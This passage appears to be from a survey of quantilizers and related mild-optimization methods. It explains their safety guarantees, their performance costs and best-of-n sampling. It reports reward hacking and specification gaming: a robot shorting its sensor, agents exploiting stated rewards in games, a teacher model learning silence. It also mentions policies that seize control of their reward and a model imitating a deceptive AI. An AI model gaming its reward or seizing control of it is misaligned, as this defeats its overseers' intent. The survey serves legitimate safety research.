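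If the adversary has no limits, any departure from the base distribution is unsafe. If the agent splits evenly between a and b, the adversary can lower the value of a by 1,000 and raise the value of d by 1,000. The average over γ doesn't change, but the agent loses 500 on average, and the adversary can make this loss as large as it likes. The adversary can do this to every strategy except exact imitation, because any other strategy takes some action more often than people do and another less often.

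Carey expects the last row to describe an AI that carries out wide-ranging tasks on its own, since its actions could have enormous good or bad effects. Quantilizing might still suit a narrower task if the utility function and the human demonstrations together capture everything important, and the agent doesn't remove large benefits that nobody noticed. A modest improvement over human performance must also be enough for the task.

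### Limiting the number of errors

A designer who can't limit the average error might be able to limit how many situations the errors affect. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

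Some assumption about the errors is necessary because a world where the shower's reward is false and the cake-baking reward is real can look exactly like a world where the opposite is true. The paper measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knows which world it is in. With no limit on the errors, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

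The paper therefore assumes that only a limited number of states have false rewards and that good states are common. With rewards between 0 and 1, at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more, and so on. It also assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible, because the state with the highest observed reward might be a false one. An agent that tries to infer the true rewards can do as badly, because it can't tell which states are false and usually ends up preferring a single state too.

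An agent that chooses at random among states with high observed reward does not depend on any single state. Suppose there are 10,000 states, 100 of them have false rewards, and at least 1,000 have a true reward of at least 0.9. The agent accepts any state with an observed reward of at least 0.9. In the worst case, the 100 false states are worthless but look acceptable, so the agent chooses among 1,100 states and earns at least 0.9 × 1,000/1,100, or about 0.82, on average. Once it has explored, it loses at most about 0.18 per step compared with the best possible agent.

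A threshold that is too high or too low weakens the guarantee. At 0.99, the agent can count on only 100 good states against 100 false ones, so the guarantee falls to about 0.5. At 0.5, the false states hardly matter, but the guarantee is again about 0.5 because the agent accepts mediocre states.

This fixed-threshold agent needs no human base distribution and relies instead on the assumption that good states greatly outnumber false ones. That assumption may be reasonable for broken sensors, but it would be hard to defend for an agent that can create new ways to deceive its own sensors.

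Better information can help an agent more than randomizing can. If the agent receives reports about a state's reward from other states, and fewer than half of these reports can be false, a majority vote gives the true reward. The paper shows that an agent with such information about every state can reduce its average regret to zero over time.

### Learning the base distribution

Designers rarely have a trusted distribution they can sample from at will, so they train a model on records of what people did. The safety guarantee then compares the agent with the model instead of with the people. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer might take it as often as one time in 100. More data helps slowly, because a million safe decisions, without other information, don't justify putting the chance of an unsafe one far below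 one in a million.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem for KL regularization, a closely related method that developers use to train language models. The agent maximizes reward while keeping its KL divergence from a base model small. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* connects the two methods through a family of penalties with an adjustable order. The penalty is the KL divergence at order 1, and at infinite order it depends only on the highest ratio between the agent's and the base model's probabilities, which is what a quantilizer limits.

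A KL limit is weaker than a quantilizer's cap. A 0.1-quantilizer takes a one-in-a-million action at most one time in 100,000. Its KL divergence is at most 3.3 bits, but an agent limited only by that bound could take the same action about 20 percent of the time. KL divergence is an average over everything the agent does, so the agent can make one rare action far more likely and still stay within the limit.

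Cohen and colleagues proved that a KL limit can fail even when the base model is an ideal predictor. Their predictor includes every computable account of how people behave and gives more weight to accounts with shorter programs.

1. Take any account of human behavior, and write a second one that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time. After that, the second account predicts that people will follow a nearly optimal policy for the agent's utility function.
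2. The second program needs only some extra code to describe the event, the utility function and the search for a policy. If this takes n bits, the second account starts with at least 1/2^n of the first one's weight.
3. Until the event happens, both accounts make identical predictions, so no amount of data can tell them apart.
4. When the event happens, the predictor therefore still gives the nearly optimal policy at least 1/2^n of its probability. The agent can switch to that policy for a KL cost of about n bits.

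This is dangerous if nearly optimal policies are harmful, for example because the surest way to earn the maximum reward is to seize control of it. The people who supplied the data might never have done that. The penalty for switching to such a policy also doesn't depend on how long the agent follows it afterward. More data raises the penalty only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this increase is extremely slow.

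The same argument applies to quantilizers, but a moderate q gives much more protection. Suppose the extra code takes 50 bits. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses one policy for its whole life can make the switch at most 100 times as likely as the model does, so its probability rises from 1/2^50 to less than one in ten trillion. If it quantilizes every decision separately, the factor can reach 10^16 after eight decisions, which is more than 2^50, so the caps no longer prevent the agent from following the policy every time.

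The proof uses an idealized predictor that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent started from this model and wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the original model wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (about 14 or 29 bits).

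With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first silences used up much of the allowance, but they made further silence more probable under the base model, so continuing used almost no more nats. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. A shift of 10 nats corresponds to turning a one-in-22,000 conversation into a typical one, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are persistently silent even that often. When GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the transcripts, it rated the original model's teacher above the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time.

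The experiment supports one part of the theory, that an agent can push a predictive model into simple behavior that people rarely show. Because silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward, the experiment doesn't show that nearly optimal policies are simple in general, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

Prompted language models have a similar weakness. Carey points out that they can be modeled as quantilizers in which q is the probability that a person would write the prompt. Restricting a distribution to an event with probability q can make any outcome at most 1/q times as likely, which is the same cap as before. But a long prompt might have a probability of one in 10^30, in which case the cap would be 10^30 times the human rate of harm, which is almost no protection.

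Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this with a pessimistic base model, which considers every account of human behavior that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true account is among those considered, no action gets more probability than people would give it. A quantilizer using these lower probabilities would regain its cost bound relative to the people themselves.

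The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If they add up to 0.3 in an unfamiliar situation, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 can at most double them to 0.6, so it must ask for help at least 40 percent of the time. Requests for help become rarer as the model learns, but nobody had a practical way to build such a model when Cohen and colleagues wrote. They suggest training several models and comparing their predictions, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same plausible account. A reply in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, describes training quantilizers in general as an open problem.

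## How much performance these designs give up

An agent that samples from its good actions scores lower, by its own stated utility, than one that always takes the best action. When MIRI announced the quantilizer, it acknowledged that agents which avoid the very best strategies reduce the benefits of highly capable AI along with the risks. The size of the loss depends on how widely the utilities of ordinary actions vary and on whether the stated utility is accurate for the actions that score highest.

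### What a looser cost bound buys

A quantilizer's expected utility is the mean utility of the top fraction q of its base distribution. Lowering q raises this mean but also raises the cost factor, 1/q. The table compares three kinds of base distribution. In the heavy-tailed one, every action is worth at least 1, and the chance of drawing an action worth more than x is 1/x².

| q | Cost factor | Utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Normal utilities, in standard deviations above the mean | Heavy-tailed utilities |
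|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.76 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.67 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.9995 | 3.37 | 63 |

With evenly spread utilities, a 0.1-quantilizer is within 0.05 of the maximum, so a designer has little reason to lower q further. With normal utilities, the first tenfold loosening of the bound adds 1.76 standard deviations, the second adds 0.91 and the third 0.70. The best of a million draws would average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the 0.1-quantilizer gets roughly a third of that improvement. With heavy tails, each tenfold loosening multiplies the expected utility by about 3.2, so returns don't diminish, and a designer who chooses a cautious q gives up nearly everything a maximizer could achieve.

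Suppose a task either succeeds or fails, and actions drawn from the base distribution succeed with probability p. Successful actions rank highest, so they fill the quantilizer's top fraction q first. The quantilizer therefore succeeds with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is at least q. To have an even chance of doing something people achieve once in a million attempts, it needs q = 0.000002, which allows costs up to 500,000 times the base level.

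Whether that is tolerable depends on how rare disasters are under the same distribution. If disasters have base probability d and the designer wants to guarantee a risk of at most r, then q must be at least d/r, so the chance of success is at most rp/d. For example, if one action in a million succeeds, one in a billion causes a disaster, and the permitted risk is one in 10,000, the agent can succeed 10 percent of the time. If disasters are as common as successes, it can succeed only one time in 10,000. A quantilizer is therefore useful for a hard task only if people succeed at it much more often than they cause the disaster.

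The loss is larger on longer tasks. In Taylor's number game, ranking both rounds together instead of separately lowered the total from about 1.88 to 1.67. With a hundred rounds and the same q of 1/8, imitation earns 50 and a maximizer earns 100. Quantilizing each round separately earns about 94, but ranking whole sequences earns only about 55. The total of a hundred random numbers is rarely far from 50, so even the top eighth of sequences are only slightly better than average. Lowering q to 0.001 raises the total for whole sequences to only about 60. An agent that keeps one cost bound for a whole long task therefore performs much like the people it copies, unless those people sometimes do far better than usual.

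The other designs let the designer choose directly how much performance to give up. If utilities are normally distributed, an agent that samples from γ among actions at least two standard deviations above the mean averages about 2.37 standard deviations above it, however much better the best action is. An aspiration policy gives up any performance above its target.

### Early experiments

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on modified versions of three standard reinforcement learning tasks. In each task, the agent received a stated reward that differed from the true score. Carey trained one agent to maximize the stated reward, another to imitate human demonstrations, and several quantilizers to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest stated reward. He repeated the runs with five random seeds.

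| Task | Stated reward | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers' true score compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | how far right the car is | stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | somewhat lower |
| Hopper | how far the robot leans forward | leaned forward and fell over | much higher at q = 0.01, about the same otherwise |
| Video Pinball | the game score | trapped the ball between two bumpers | somewhat lower |

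The quantilizers beat the maximizer on the true score in all three tasks, but only one of the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation, so the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too strong. The successful value of q is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 in its methods but includes 0.1 and 0.01 in its results.

The results didn't match the theory either. The quantilizers did best in Hopper, but only Video Pinball met the conditions for a guarantee, because the hidden part of its score could only be a penalty. Differences in the demonstrations probably explain this. People who leaned forward more in Hopper also tended to score better, so ranking by lean selected better examples to copy. Carey also had 3,835 recordings for Hopper but only 380 for Video Pinball. The top 1 percent would be about 38 recordings for Hopper and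 four for Video Pinball, and four is very little for a neural network to learn from.

Heitzig and an intern later tried to train aspiration policies by trial and error. They adapted Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action. Ordinary Q-learning calculates these estimates as if the agent will take the best action at the next step. Their first version instead aimed for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest.

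This worked predictably in bandit problems, where actions bring rewards but don't affect what the agent can do next. The average reward rose linearly with λ. In a simple task where actions did affect later options, the expected total was 20λ², so setting λ to 1/2 gave 5 instead of the 10 a designer might expect. A designer could choose how hard the agent tried without being able to tell in advance what total this would produce.

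The second version started from a target total and adjusted it after each step. The simplest adjustment subtracts each reward from the remaining target, but this can leave a target that the agent can't reach. For example, an agent aiming for 10 might receive 15 at the first step and then need −5. Rescaling the target to the range still within reach avoids this in theory, but it made training unstable, and simple subtraction worked better. The results were promising in bandit problems but weaker in more complex settings, including a small grid world.

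The difficulty shows a disadvantage of not maximizing that doesn't depend on the chosen target. A maximizer can pick the best action even if all its estimates are far too low, as long as their order is right, but an agent that aims for a total of 10 needs accurate estimates. Early in training, the estimates were too low, so the agent calculated that it needed to take the best actions just to reach its target. With a million training steps instead of 100,000, rescaling matched subtraction in a boat-racing task and a repeated bandit problem.

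### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a much more widely used relative of quantilizing. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The reward model is a second model trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Its score is the stated utility here, and the language model's distribution of answers is the base distribution.

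Best-of-n is close to a quantilizer with q = 1/n. If a designer approximates a 0.1-quantilizer with only ten draws, the best tenth contains a single answer, so the method is the same as best-of-10.

Both methods also have the same cap on expected cost, n times that of the base model. Best-of-n stays within it because it can return an answer only if that answer is among the n drawn, and the chance of drawing a given answer at least once is at most n times its base probability.

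Within that cap, the quantilizer gets a higher stated score than best-of-n. With normal scores, the top tenth averages 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of ten averages 1.54. For the top hundredth and the best of a hundred, the averages are 2.67 and 2.51. Best-of-n scores slightly lower because all ten draws fall outside the top tenth about 35 percent of the time, whereas an exact 0.1-quantilizer always picks from the top tenth. But best-of-10 stays closer to the base model in KL divergence, at about 2.0 bits compared with 3.3 for the quantilizer.

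### When a higher stated score means a worse answer

If the reward model is wrong about the answers it scores highest, selecting more strongly for high scores can make the result worse. Suppose the reward model scores each answer by its percentile, from 0 to 1. An answer's true value equals its score, except that the top 5 percent of answers score highly because of a mistake in the reward model and have a true value of 0. The table gives the average true value of the chosen answer.

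| n | Best-of-n | Quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0 |

Quantilizing and best-of-n both improve on the base model at first, then get worse as selection gets stronger. The best quantilizer, with q at about 0.31, scores 0.69, while a maximizer scores 0. Quantilizing beats best-of-n under mild selection but does worse under strong selection. At q = 0.05, all of the quantilizer's answers come from the worthless 5 percent, whereas the best of 20 answers falls outside it about a third of the time.

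A quantilizer that also skipped the top 5 percent, sampling evenly between the 85th and 95th percentiles, would do better still, with an average of 0.90. But the designer would need to know where the errors are. If the designer knows only their average size, the errors could just as easily be among the lower-scoring actions, and discarding the highest scores gives up stated utility without improving the worst case. Skipping the top can be the best choice if the designer instead assumes that errors grow quickly as the score rises.

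Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that the true value of best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem doesn't show that every reward model produces a rise and then a fall, although they describe that pattern as inevitable. With an accurate reward model, increasing n keeps raising the true value. The theorem does simplify the search for the best n, because a designer who finds a peak in the true value needn't look for a higher one elsewhere.

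They also ran a controlled test in which a small language model wrote 60,000 answers to one prompt. The true score matched the stated score except at the very top, where a higher stated score meant a lower true one. As n grew, best-of-n's average true score rose and then fell. Even when the mismatch affected only the top 5 percent, a tuned alternative beat best-of-n by about 10 percent once n reached roughly 50.

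The alternative, soft best-of-n, also draws n answers but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 each drawn answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-n. Unlike a quantilizer, which ignores score differences above its cutoff, soft best-of-n favors higher scores while giving every drawn answer some chance.

A second test by Khalaf and colleagues used reward models whose errors came from training rather than being inserted by the researchers. They treated an established reward model as the source of true scores and trained much smaller ones on its preferences, in some runs with 25 percent noise in the labels. The small models scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true score peaked and then fell, and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ kept it at the peak. In others, selecting by the small model's scores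 lowered the true score from the start, so it was best not to select at all. Because the "true" scores also came from a trained model, the test doesn't show how people would have judged the answers.

Finding the right λ or n also requires some true scores. Khalaf and colleagues propose collecting them once, for example from a more expensive reward model, and using the resulting setting from then on. This is practical for ordinary answers that someone can check, but helps much less when the errors are catastrophic or too rare to appear in the sample.

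### How error grows with selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the eventual decline without assuming that the errors are at the top. They suppose that the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on answers drawn from the base model. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that they include a good one, but it also gives the reward model's errors more influence on the choice. The loss from these errors grows at most in proportion to √N × ε. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000, ignoring constant factors. They proved that in some cases the loss does grow at this rate.

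The same calculation applies to a quantilizer, with 1/q in place of N, so its expected error is at most ε/√q. When only the average error was limited to ε, the worst-case penalty was ε/q. With ε and q both at 0.01, the bound falls from 1 to 0.1. It is lower because limiting squared error is a stronger assumption, which leaves less room for the rare but enormous mistakes that a quantilizer is supposed to guard against.

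Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best possible method if good behavior doesn't require making any answer much more likely than it is under the base model. A quantilizer caps this same ratio between an answer's new probability and its probability under the base model. If good behavior requires a large ratio for a few answers but only a modest one on average, best-of-N can fall short at every N.

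Their alternative gives each answer a probability equal to its base probability multiplied by (score − cutoff)/β, or 0 if the score is below the cutoff. A larger β spreads the choice over more answers. This is the p = 2 rule from Diffractor's family of worst-case agents, in which the quantilizer is the p = 1 rule. β controls how cautious the agent is and N controls only the number of draws, so extra computing makes the sampling more accurate without making the agent more extreme. Performance can still fall a little as N grows, but not below a guaranteed level.

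The tests of both methods used school mathematics problems, four reward models and a small language model called Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-N chose from 8,192 answers to each question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.61 | +0.87 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +4.10 | +5.61 |
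| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.12 | +12.03 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.12 | +12.44 |

With the weakest reward model, selecting the highest-scoring answer gave worse results than not selecting. The cautious method avoided this, although its gain of 0.87 was smaller than its margin of error of 0.94. With the two largest reward models, the methods performed about equally well. Results on harder mathematics and on science questions were mixed, and many of the differences were not statistically significant.

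The comparison somewhat favors the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best β but fix N at 8,192 for best-of-N. A smaller N might have avoided much of the damage. They also note that these tasks suit best-of-N, since each answer is either right or wrong. They expect a larger difference if graders also check the reasoning, but leave that test to future work.

### Paying for the draws

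At q = 0.001, a quantilizer that works by sampling has to generate and score about a thousand actions to choose one. For even odds of success on the one-in-a-million task, it needs about half a million.

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) argues that quantilizing a language model improves results too little for the computing it takes. Selecting the best thousandth of outputs applies about ten bits of optimization, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000, but takes a thousand times as much computing. Using that computing to train a larger model for longer would probably improve results more. Jermyn also doubts that the added safety is worth it. Mild selection gives results little better than a capable person's, and strong selection reaches answers that are improbable for any person, perhaps including ones in which the language model imitates a deceptive AI.

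One commenter replied that a quantilizer should be compared with other powerful systems, not with the model it samples from. A quantilizer can't be safer than its base distribution, but it might be much safer than a system trained only to maximize reward. The commenter agreed that the performance penalty mattered and suggested training a second model on the selected outputs. The thousand draws would then happen during training, and the finished model would need only one draw per decision. Carey's quantilizers worked similarly, since each learned from the best demonstrations and didn't search when it acted. With a second model, the cost bound depends on how closely that model copies the selected distribution.

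Another commenter proposed training the model on data that records how well each attempt went. The designer could then ask directly for an attempt in the top 5 percent, without generating and discarding the rest. Feeding the model's outputs back into its training data would gradually raise the standard. But this can also multiply the caps on how much more likely an action becomes. If each round selected the top 5 percent of the previous round's distribution, three rounds could make an action 8,000 times as likely as it was originally. Jermyn accepted that a gradual path might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but thought it could still lead step by step from an ordinary person to a dangerous model.

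The algorithm in Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) computes the quantilal policy without sampling when the designer can list the states and knows how actions change them. The number of draws is therefore a problem mainly for agents that can generate actions but can't compute the whole distribution, including any agent built on a language model.

### Competing with a maximizer

A developer might accept these losses in performance if every competitor did. But if one trading firm uses a quantilizer and its rival uses a maximizer, the rival earns more whenever the stated utility is accurate. The first firm could lose its customers even though its program was safer. Choosing the highest of 8,192 scores did no visible harm with the two largest reward models, so a developer with a reward model that good would see little reason not to maximize.

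The reply is that a maximizing rival does better only where the stated utility is accurate. In the example with percentile scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.31 averages 0.84 if the reward model is right about the top 5 percent of answers, while a maximizer gets 1. If those answers are worthless, the quantilizer averages 0.69 and the maximizer gets 0. The quantilizer therefore does better on average if the chance that they are worthless is above about 18 percent. If the top answers might instead be harmful, with a true value of −9, that threshold falls to about 2 percent.

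This gives a developer a good self-interested reason to stop short of maximizing, if the developer bears the losses from its mistakes. But a firm whose program crashes the market bears only part of the loss. If the firm counts the top answers as worth 0 while they are worth −9 to everyone together, it will still prefer the maximizer at a 10 percent chance of error, even though the quantilizer would be much better overall. The reason is also weak for a developer who expects a competitor to capture the market before any mistake appears.

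A developer who adopts a quantilizer still has to choose q. *explained simply quantilizers* presents this as an advantage, since users can set q according to how much risk they will tolerate. But it also gives a developer under pressure an easy way to make the program appear to perform better. In the same example, lowering q from 0.31 to 0.1 and then to 0.05 raises the average stated score from 0.84 to 0.95 and then to 0.975. If the reward model is wrong about the top 5 percent, the true value falls from 0.69 to 0.46 and then to 0, which a developer who looks only at the stated score would not see.
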